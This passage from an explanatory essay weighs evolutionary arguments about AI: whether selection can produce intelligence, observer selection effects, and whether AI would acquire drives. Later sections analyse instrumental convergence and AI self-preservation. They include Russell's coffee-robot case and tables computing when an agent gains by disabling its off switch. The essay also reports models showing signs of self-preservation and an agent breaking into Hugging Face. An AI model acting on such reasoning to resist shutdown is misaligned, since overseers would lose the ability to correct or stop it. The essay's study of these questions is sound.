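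None of Prinz's points concern whether selection in a computer could produce a mind. Two other critics came closer to that question, according to *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), which presents a symposium on Chalmers's paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott denied that people could keep improving artificial evolution to get ever more intelligent systems. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky thought that evolution might have needed too much complexity for anyone to repeat it soon. Chalmers answered Plotnitsky that any process that resembles evolution in the relevant respects will do, so nobody has to repeat the history of life. But because of the worries about complexity and luck, he now gives the evolutionary argument a "secondary role" behind the argument from brain emulation.

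### Luck that nobody would notice

Bats and dolphins navigate by sonar. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find it on Earth, so it probably isn't. Shulman points out that we can't make the same inference about intelligence, because any creature that wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only places with observers in them get observed. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme example, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence, yet every civilisation still finds that evolution produced it on its own planet.

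Step 2 of the argument therefore needs more support than our existence provides. How much more depends on an unsettled dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also treat your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

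Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under self-sampling alone, you should think heads and tails equally likely. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, you should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent are if it landed tails. If you add self-indication, you start out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that your room is one of the first ten then makes the odds even.

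Suppose you at first consider two theories about intelligence equally likely. On the "easy" theory, intelligence evolves on one in 10 planets with life, and on the "hard" theory, it evolves on one in 10 billion. Suppose too that the universe has 10²⁰ planets with life and that all civilisations are about the same size.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations in the universe | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
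| Share of civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Odds under self-sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under self-indication | 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

Under self-sampling you learn nothing, since every observer would see the same thing under both theories. Self-indication multiplies each theory's probability by the number of observers it predicts, which makes "easy" a billion times as likely.

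The size of the universe matters here. If only one planet had life, the hard theory would almost certainly leave the universe with nobody in it, so the fact that somebody exists would favour "easy" by a billion to one under self-sampling as well. In a universe with 10²⁰ such planets, somebody was bound to exist on either theory, so the fact that somebody exists favours neither.

Self-indication seems to help the evolutionary argument, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, ordinary evidence could make it a trillion trillion times as likely that intelligence is hard to evolve as that it is easy, and someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is easy. They should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave the idea any nonzero probability.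 Facts about our own planet still have some influence. If intelligence evolved very quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would arise as late as ours or see such an empty sky, so self-indication favours the view that intelligence evolves easily but not too easily. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. People who want the fossil record to count for more than this would have to rely on self-sampling and look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't influence.

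### What other animals and old rocks can show

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence, and whatever it depends on, evolved at least once among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved elsewhere. Convergent evolution, in which a similar ability evolves independently in a distant branch of the tree of life, is therefore informative.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was something like a tiny worm, with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty, who bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Elephants split off about 100 million years ago, and by some accounts they rival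 the great apes. So getting from a worm's nervous system to fairly clever animals can't be extraordinarily hard.

But this evidence does not rule out luck. An octopus's brain might work in a way that evolution could never have developed to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't be developed into a physicist. The worm itself might also have been a fluke. Nervous systems like its own evolved only once, and the worm may have had some obscure feature that made later brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them rely on light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that the common ancestor already had.

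The last possibility is that the hard step was from clever animals to people, since human-level intelligence has evolved only once. But evolving only once isn't strong evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and all the other hominins are gone.

Intelligence appeared on Earth about four fifths of the way through the period in which the planet can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. There is no obvious reason why the typical time to evolve intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared early. It is therefore probably much longer, in which case most planets like ours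 never produce intelligent life.

The economist Robin Hanson used a thought experiment about locks to show what such luck would look like. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only from those who succeed. The easy locks take them about as long as usual. The hard locks all take about the same time, typically a quarter of an hour, even if one would normally take 100 hours and another a million years, because you never hear from anyone who ran out of time.

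In evolution, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If n hard steps must happen in order, each with a small, constant chance per year, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*ⁿ. Among the planets that succeed, the share that finish in the first four fifths of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ. This share is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven, about 1 per cent for twenty and two in 10 billion for a hundred. Earth's history is therefore compatible with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds.

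Hard steps also tend to be spread out in time, so more than one is unlikely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Other hard steps could be much older, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, and engineers don't have to repeat those. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom think that self-sampling gives step 2 mixed and perhaps moderate support. Shulman adds that if the difficult part came long before humans, AI as clever as a person might follow AI as clever as a mouse or a chimpanzee with little warning.

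### Going beyond the human level

All of this concerns reaching human intelligence. Evolution has never produced anything more intelligent than humans, so the argument that we can build what evolution has produced does not extend to superhuman AI, which the singularity argument depends on.

There is still some indirect evidence that intelligence above the human level is possible. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had come close to an upper limit so recently. The constraints on animal brains also make it unlikely that we are near such a limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an AI company can use many megawatts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that we are probably about the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation. Civilisation takes thousands of years to develop and brains take far longer to evolve, so the first species clever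 enough to start one would have done so before it became any cleverer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more ambitious argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. The two lineages separated a few hundred thousand generations ago, a short time in evolutionary terms, yet only humans have developed the technology to reach the moon. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for much of that time even though brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so the added intelligence must have kept providing a reproductive advantage that outweighed the energy it required. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that improvements in intelligence did not bring steeply diminishing returns up to the human level. If that remained true beyond the human level, another modest improvement in design might produce something that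 surpasses us as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

This is better evidence about the path up to humans than about the path beyond them. Returns could hold steady for 6 million years and then fall. Selection also favored ancestors who had more surviving children, which may have depended more on gossip and alliances than on anything that helps a person design a computer.

The bigger problem is that no individual human could go to the moon either. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their dominance mainly to culture accumulated over many generations, and that human brains are not very impressive without it. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't know all the steps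 for preparing it safely, and it probably made them ill. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but lacked knowledge that no one person could have worked out in time.

Experiments also support this. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave a long series of tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better when they had to learn a solution by watching someone else.

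History fits too, since people have had brains of roughly modern size for a few hundred thousand years but for most of that time had little beyond stone tools and fire. Chalmers reports Hanson's observation that the intelligence of whole communities has grown over the past 100,000 years by something like the difference between a mouse and a human. Changes in individual brains can't explain much of that growth.

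Yudkowsky's side can reasonably answer that chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, so something about the human brain must let people learn from culture, and a fairly small amount of evolution produced it. But this may have been a threshold that a species crosses only once. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it isn't surprising that a modest change in what it selected for greatly improved that ability. Developers already select AI systems for usefulness, so he expects their progress to be smoother.

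If Henrich is right, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence that a slightly better brain can achieve enormously more. Language models have also already absorbed much of human culture and can't gain it a second time, though they could add to it unusually quickly. When the psychiatrist Chris Nunn worried that AI would leave out culture, Chalmers answered that people could build it in by surrounding an AI with other intelligent systems. Such a society would have a large advantage over ours, because every copy of a trained model starts with everything the model has learned, while each human child has to begin again. But its members would still have to test their new ideas, and some experiments take years no matter how clever the experimenter is.

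## The view that a mind has only the drives its history gave it

People who fear an AI more capable than any person usually expect it to resist being switched off, gather resources and push humans aside. Intelligent animals do at least some of these things, and critics have long attributed this entirely to natural selection. Because an AI has a different history, these critics expect it to have different drives, or none.

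### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker separates intelligence from motivation in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. In his view, the two come together in humans because natural selection is a competition, and our ancestors used their intelligence to beat rivals and amass resources. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, ingenious creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker thinks fearing an AI takeover makes about as much sense as fearing that jet planes will one day seize our cattle because they outfly eagles.

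The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They treat intelligence as an adaptation that, like horns, can help an animal dominate others but doesn't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight over them. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

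Neither Pinker nor LeCun has softened his position since. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) responds to a new list of Pinker's reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction after the rogue AI incidents of 2026.

Male and female elephants are a good test of whether the drive for dominance depends on selection, because they are presumably about equally clever but differ in what selection rewarded. They don't test other drives, since both sexes avoid death and look for food. To see whether the fear of death also depends on selection, we need animals for which staying alive wasn't the best way to pass on their genes. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but workers rarely reproduce, and their genes spread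 through the queen they defend. The male Australian redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating, and males that get eaten tend to father more young. Both animals risk their lives when doing so spreads more of their genes, which is what we'd expect if selection produced self-preservation.

### Why living things care what happens to them

Heylighen gives a much fuller account of how such drives arise. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences for some options over others. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a ball pushed off course doesn't correct its path. He argues that they differ because living things constantly rebuild their own parts, a process called *autopoiesis* (Greek for "self-production"), and die if they stop.

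An organism needs a steady supply of food and energy to keep rebuilding itself. A river also lasts only while water flows through it, but gravity drives that flow, and the river has no way to respond to a drought. Organisms that didn't respond to shortages died out, and those that survived have an internal drive to keep the supply coming.

An animal that eats a poisonous berry may not live to learn from it. Animals therefore evolved internal substitutes for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors". For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit the berry out before the poison can kill it. Even a bacterium has a simple version, which makes it change direction when the food around it gets scarcer.

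The selectors come in layers, and the later ones usually let us anticipate events further ahead. Pain makes you pull away from a thorn, but if you can see the bush and imagine the pain, you can avoid touching it. Each selector fails in some cases, as when a taste for sweetness leads someone to eat poisonous fruit, but evolution kept adding others that partly compensate. The selectors don't combine into a single score and often conflict, as when a hungry person on a diet sees a cake. People can also imagine several futures and choose one to aim for. Heylighen calls this *autotely*, or setting one's own goals.

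He thinks language models differ from living things in two ways. They are *allopoietic*, which means that they produce something other than themselves, as a car factory does. They are also *allotelic*, which means that their goals come from someone else. A model can break a task into smaller goals, but these serve the goal in the user's prompt. If the power failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restart it.

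Heylighen accepts that models have preferences. He regards training as a kind of vicarious selection, because feedback strengthens successful responses and weakens unsuccessful ones. A model also picks up many human values from the text it learns to predict. But he calls the results "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values", because nothing the model prefers helps keep it alive.

Suppose a model writes that a question makes it anxious. Its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same, and so do its answers to other users. If someone deletes the conversation, no trace of the reported anxiety remains. When a person gets anxious, their hormone levels change and their muscles tense for a while, and they may behave differently for days. Heylighen doubts that giving the model a robot body would make much difference, because a robot is mostly hard, inert material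 that needs little more than electricity.

This is a good explanation of why a dog minds an injury and a printer doesn't mind a paper jam, but it is a less convincing test of which systems will pursue a goal persistently. A thermostat can counteract the cold for twenty years without producing any of its own parts. Saying that a model's goals come from outside doesn't help much either, because nobody chose to feel hunger, which is a product of selection. Hunger is an inherent value in Heylighen's sense because it keeps a living body going, but a system could keep pursuing a goal without having such a body.

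The engineer and artist Ali Hossaini also contrasts organisms with machines, but reaches a more worrying conclusion. Evolution produced stubborn, self-maintaining agents such as bacteria and slime moulds long before it produced much thinking, so Hossaini fears that people could build such agents without first building a superintelligence. Heylighen agrees that researchers may be able to simulate simple self-producing networks, but thinks anything like a real organism is a long way off.

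### A mind with no self to defend

If the drive to survive protects a self, a mind without a lasting self might not have that drive. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, explored this idea in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), whose title uses the Zen word for awakening. Evolution shaped human thinking mainly to keep one body and its children alive, so people treat the line between themselves and everything else as fundamental. They fear ceasing to exist, and they urgently want to know whether they would survive having their minds copied into a computer.

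Shanahan borrows an imaginary creature from the philosopher John Campbell. It often splits in two, like an amoeba, with each half keeping all its memories, and it often merges with others of its kind. Shanahan adds that it must stay whole for long enough between these events to finish a train of thought. A society of such creatures could do science, and could even wonder, as Descartes did, whether the world was an illusion. They would more naturally conclude that there is thought than reach Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Questions about personal survival would mean little to them. Software can copy and join memories much more easily than an animal can, so an AI could be like this.

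Such an AI might see no reason to reproduce or improve itself. The chain of ever more intelligent machines would then stop soon after it passed the human level. Chalmers counted this lack of motivation as a likely reason for a singularity not to happen.

Shanahan says he isn't making a prediction. He allows that people could build any number of destructive AIs that never lose their sense of self, and that machines might go far beyond human intelligence before any of them lost it. The comforting conclusion is weaker still if, as he suspects, creative intelligence requires a vast number of parallel processes to act as one whole with a unified purpose. He says such a whole has a purpose that others can thwart and an integrity that they can threaten, and that it might suffer and act to relieve its suffering. If so, a machine could have something to protect because of how it is organised, even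 without an evolutionary past.

Today's language models already resemble Campbell's creature in some ways. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and a user can continue the same conversation in two different directions. The engineer Eric Drexler similarly observes in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that what people call an AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for one job and then shut down. Copies of a model can share what they learn, so knowledge persists even if no individual copy does.

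### What selection acts on in machine learning

Drexler also argues that developers select for performance. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Researchers then keep the designs that learn well, the training methods that reliably produce useful systems, and the data that leads to the behaviour they want. None of this rewards a system for lasting longer. Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive until it reproduced, but developers can throw a model away and still use what they learned from it. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

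*Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex post about an earlier Drexler report, predicted that AI would remain a set of separate specialised programs, much as Kelly did. That now looks wrong, but Drexler's point about survival doesn't depend on it, because a model can have many abilities without any interest in its own future.

Boudry thinks much of the confusion comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to preserve itself, while a program's are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. He blames this confusion for a dispute over *Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Séb Krier of Google objected that the scenario assumes AI must come as "a unitary entity with drives of its own". The project replied that it had predicted many AIs with many different goals.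 Boudry thinks this reply misses the objection, which was that the scenario still treats each AI as a single agent with coherent drives.

Boudry makes a similar distinction about deception. A moth whose wings fool predators doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes for those wings spread because the deception works. When a deployed language model says something false, its future copies don't depend on whether anyone believes it. He therefore calls this only the appearance of deception, as a chatbot's declaration of love is only the appearance of romance.

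A con man who is too old to have children is still lying, even though his lies can't gain him descendants. His drives come from past selection, and they persist even when they no longer help spread his genes. Similarly, a model might keep making false statements because its training rewarded them, even if it gains nothing from them now.

Boudry also oversimplifies how animals behave. He says their drives don't vary with context, while Heylighen says that evolved values are inconsistent and that different situations trigger different ones. If Heylighen is right, dependence on context is a poor way to tell an animal's goals from a program's. Self-preservation is a better candidate, but then we need to know whether anything other than natural selection can produce it.

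### What follows from a different history

In its simplest form, the argument is that natural selection gave animals these drives, AI didn't go through natural selection, and AI therefore lacks them. The same reasoning would imply that aeroplanes can't fly, because natural selection gave birds flight and aeroplanes didn't go through it. Pinker's jets are a good example of engineers copying an ability without the appetite that went with it. But engineers can also build machines that behave like predators, such as military drones that circle for hours until they pick up a radar signal and then dive at its source.

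A weaker version of this view is easier to defend. Drives as specific as a fear of death don't appear without a cause, and Boudry is right that we can't assume they will come with superintelligence. Anyone who predicts that an AI will have such drives therefore has the burden of explaining where they would come from, but the argument doesn't show that they can't.

Drexler comes close to accepting this, and his essay is more cautious than its title. He distinguishes "foundational" drives, which organise everything about an animal, from "contingent" ones that particular conditions might produce in an AI. Such conditions include reinforcement learning (training by reward), imitation of people, designs that keep a goal in place, and economic pressure. He also grants that people could build contingent drives on purpose. He finds these drives less worrying because better training, design and regulation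 could deal with them. But they can still do harm if people don't take those steps.

Imitation is the hardest source of drives to dismiss. Natural selection didn't act on language models directly, but it did act on the people who wrote their training text. Those people feared death, wanted money and schemed for promotion, and they wrote about it at length. Heylighen thinks it "highly unlikely" that a model's training texts would include criminal plans for murder or theft, because authors want readers to find their ideas acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with *Macbeth* and most crime fiction, which include such plans. He is right that writers usually condemn murder, but a model that learns this from their stories also learns how murders are committed.

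The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says advanced models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* says such behaviour probably comes from patterns in the models' training data and from their trouble following instructions. If it comes from those patterns, the models have acquired second-hand the history they were supposed to lack. Drexler thinks that learned patterns depend more on context than an animal's drives do, and that developers can change them more easily. That is plausible, but the behaviour can matter even if it is only an imitation, because an AI agent that imitates a schemer may have real passwords.

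Heylighen also explains why people readily see motives in machines. Our ancestors did well to suspect an agent behind any strange noise, because a false alarm usually did little harm and failing to notice a leopard could be fatal. In the 1960s, some people became attached to ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly argues that we can learn more about ourselves than about language models from stories about AI developing a will to survive. This is a good reason to distrust our first impressions of a chatbot, but people who worry about AI think that their false alarms, too, would do less harm than a missed threat.

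### What a chess computer shows

Chess programs are the most familiar evidence that great ability doesn't require drives. A typical program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best result. It beats every human, yet it does nothing to stop anyone from closing it in the middle of a game. Drexler argues more generally that rewarding a system for winning doesn't make it want to play often, or at all.

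A chess program couldn't resist being switched off even if it had a reason to, because it represents only the board and can only make legal moves. We therefore can't learn much from it about an AI that can model and act on the computer it runs on.

Chess programs protect their kings very carefully. Even AlphaZero does, though it started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It learned to protect its king without being programmed to, because checkmate loses the game. AlphaZero supports Pinker's distinction, since its skill at chess didn't give it goals outside the game. But it also shows that protective behaviour can develop without natural selection, at least for something the system needs in order to win.

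### Whether an AI would just sit there

Boudry writes that if nobody asks language models anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time". He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects the same of a superintelligent AI. Boudry's description is accurate for a language model on its own. The model is a very large calculation that turns text into more text, and nothing happens unless someone runs it.

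An AI agent is a model plus an ordinary program that keeps running it:

1. The program sends the model its task and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a web search or a command to run.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
4. The program sends the longer record back to the model, and continues until the job is done or it reaches a limit.

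One sentence from a user can start thousands of these rounds, and most of what the model reads after that results from its own earlier actions. Heylighen is still right that a model does nothing between inputs, but in an agent the gap may last less than a second. Other systems, such as trading programs that respond to the market, get their inputs without anyone typing a request. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, mentions AI that pilots vehicles, makes financial trades and regulates potentially dangerous industrial processes.

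Readers of Boudry's essay raised this objection in the comments. One noted that AI had gone from chatbots to agents that pursue goals for about an hour, and that the tasks they can handle keep getting longer. Another pointed to an agent system that broke into the AI company Hugging Face over a weekend in 2026 without human direction. In 2018 Pinker thought that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". People have since cooperated by giving agents access to the web, to software and to their own accounts.

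A job that lasts for days also takes persistence, because things go wrong and the agent has to find another way to the same result. A LessWrong discussion, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, argues that this persistence is a kind of wanting, regardless of what is going on inside the system. One commenter objected that he could plan to destroy the world without wanting to do it. The reply was that people can plan for something without wanting that particular thing, but this doesn't show that they can plan without wanting anything at all. Someone who writes such a plan might want to win an argument, for example. The discussion also acknowledges that language models don't seem to have preferences that are coherent over time unless a prompt or a surrounding program tries to give them some.

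Agents that run for days therefore don't fit either of Boudry's two senses of "goal". Their goals can persist through many setbacks and changes of plan, so "narrow" and "myopic" no longer describe those goals well. But the goals come from someone else and may disappear when the job ends, and nothing here shows that an agent wants to continue existing afterwards. Boudry and Kaplan may well be right about what an AI would do with no task. But companies that pay for expensive AI systems are unlikely to leave them without one, and some of the tasks they assign have no natural end. An agent whose job is to keep a website running indefinitely may have a reason to keep itself running too, even though none of its ancestors had to survive.

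## The view that self-preservation follows from pursuing almost any goal

An agent that maintains a website might have a reason to stay on, because it can't maintain the site once it is shut down. This reason doesn't depend on natural selection. Many people who worry about advanced AI extend the point to almost any goal, and it is their main answer to critics who argue that self-preservation comes from evolution.

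The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm unless people designed it carefully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that only wants to play chess, which he says would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, because both would help it play more or better chess.

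He defines an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complains that people still dismiss the argument because it "only applies to evolved systems", and replies that it applies equally well to committees and companies. For example, a company whose goal is to sell shoes has a reason to avoid bankruptcy, even though it has no genes to pass on.

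Omohundro uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the word is misleading, because nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good reason to. A robot might likewise have a reason to survive only until its task ends, unlike an animal, whose fear of death persists whatever it is doing.

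Omohundro mentions natural selection in his talk only to explain why agents become consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and never be better off. Rivals exploit weaknesses like this, so both evolution and markets tend to remove them. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to go further and remove weaknesses that no rival has found yet. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and that making them consistent takes effort.

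### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom agrees with much of what the critics say. He says an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it evolved, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a mind could excel at all of these and still want something pointless. He allows small exceptions, such as that a very simple system couldn't hold very complicated goals, and that a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom doesn't claim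 it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal you liked.

Pinker's separation of intelligence from motivation is close to this thesis, and Boudry accepts it outright in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress. Both disagree with Bostrom about his second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

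He qualifies most of these. An agent with good advisers may not need more intelligence itself, and one that arrives after others have claimed all the resources may gain nothing by trying to expand. Software that can copy itself may not need to protect any particular copy, but it still has a reason to ensure that some copy keeps pursuing its goal. This partly answers Shanahan, who thought that a mind without a lasting self might have nothing to defend, because a mind that doesn't care which copy survives can still have a reason to preserve its goal.

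### The coffee robot's decision

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He defended it in 2019 against LeCun and Zador, after their article on why intelligence doesn't bring a drive for dominance. A post titled *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell argued that if there is any chance of being switched off, the robot's best plan is to press the button, even though it has "no built-in survival instinct".

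Pressing Russell's button carries no penalty, but we can add one. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing a task, and there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off first. It can disable the switch for a penalty of *c*. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7. If it disables the switch, it scores 1 − *c*, so it does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is below 0.3. This result doesn't depend on the agent's ancestry, and the agent gets no points for staying on.

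The result does depend on other features of the case, as the table shows. In each row, one of these features is different and *c* is above zero.

| What is different | Score if it leaves the switch alone | Score if it disables the switch | It disables the switch when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 1 − *c* | *c* is below 0.3 |
| Its method works only half the time | 0.7 | 0.85 − *c* | *c* is below 0.15 |
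| If it is off, another agent finishes the task nine times out of ten | 0.97 | 1 − *c* | *c* is below 0.03 |
| The reward comes late, so it counts for a tenth as much | 0.07 | 0.1 − *c* | *c* is below 0.03 |
| The agent considers only the present step | 0 | −*c* | never |
| The agent considers only how well it does while it is on | 1 | 1 − *c* | never |
| The agent loses 0.5 by disobeying | 0.7 | 0.5 − *c* | never |
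| The agent knows no way to affect the switch | 0.7 | not possible | never |

For self-preservation to follow from an agent's goal, the goal must be about what happens in the world, whether or not the agent is still running. The agent must also plan beyond the present step, know of a way to avoid being switched off, and place little value on obeying. A chess program doesn't meet most of these conditions. An agent with access to the computer it runs on and a job that takes days could meet the conditions about planning and knowing a way to avoid shutdown.

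The agent has to place a large value on obeying compared with everything else it wants. If the task is worth 10 instead of 1, disabling the switch gains the agent 3, so a loss of 0.5 for disobeying no longer stops it unless *c* is also at least 2.5.

Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they might retaliate. If people would catch the agent and shut it down more than 30 per cent of the time, tampering with its off switch isn't worthwhile, even if doing so uses no resources. That risk deters the agent while people can catch it, but also gives it a reason to wait until they can't. Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around the switch. Russell replied that people also want to avoid robots they can never switch off.

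### Brakes, conditional goals and doubt

LeCun didn't dispute Russell's calculation. He said it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but gave them foolish objectives with no safeguards. He compared this to building a car without brakes. Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, citing social media platforms that choose posts to maximise clicks. When LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped doing this years earlier, Russell answered that it had stopped because the objective was wrong. By this point they were arguing about how well engineers can choose objectives, which doesn't depend on evolutionary history.

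LeCun also said that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. This is true if the robot then considers the job finished. Bostrom answers this kind of point with the example of an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it might go on checking forever and acquire more resources to check with. But it would do so only if it had nothing better to do and further checks carried almost no penalty. A penalty for using time or electricity would make it stop, so giving agents limited tasks is a safeguard, though it can't help with jobs that have no natural end.

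In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry argues that instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation connect, while natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish creatures. In the Human Progress essay, he again objects to the word "goal" and sees no reason why future AI should have goals that hold in every context. He proposes that developers give AI goals that apply only while it is running and are always subject to new instructions, perhaps with a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces its reward to zero.

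In this argument, the motive comes from the task rather than from thinking, but the agent must still act on what it works out. Any agent that is good at long jobs already does this with other obstacles, such as a full disk or a crashed server, so we'd need a reason to expect it to treat the off switch differently. Boudry's conditional goals would provide one, as shown in the row about scoring only while the agent is on. But an agent that doesn't care whether it is on also has no reason to keep its off switch working. Developers also can't write such a goal directly into a language model. They have to train the model and then find out what it learned. Omohundro claimed only that these tendencies appear unless people counteract them, and Boudry is proposing a way to do so, so the two disagree mostly about how easy that will be.

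Russell's lecture slides describe a different remedy, a robot that aims to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are, and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Suppose that the 0.3 chance of being switched off consists of exactly the cases where a person can see that finishing the task would do harm, worth −1. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it still expects 0.7, because it scores nothing when the person stops it. If it disables the switch, it also goes ahead in the harmful cases and expects 0.7 − 0.3 − *c*, or at most 0.4, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. This reason depends on the agent being unsure about the task and trusting the person to know better, so an agent that became certain it was right would lose it.

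### What most goals have in common

A few examples can't establish that self-preservation follows from almost any goal, because the claim covers a huge range of possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something similar. They used a standard model of decisions in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and gets a reward that depends on its current state, and they asked which actions would be best under *most* ways of assigning the rewards.

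Suppose an agent can either shut down forever or stay on and choose any of nine other states to remain in forever. Its reward depends only on which of the ten states it ends up in, and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the states, shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth. In the other nine tenths, the agent does better by staying on, although nobody gave it a preference for being on.

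Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many different goals. In symbols:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

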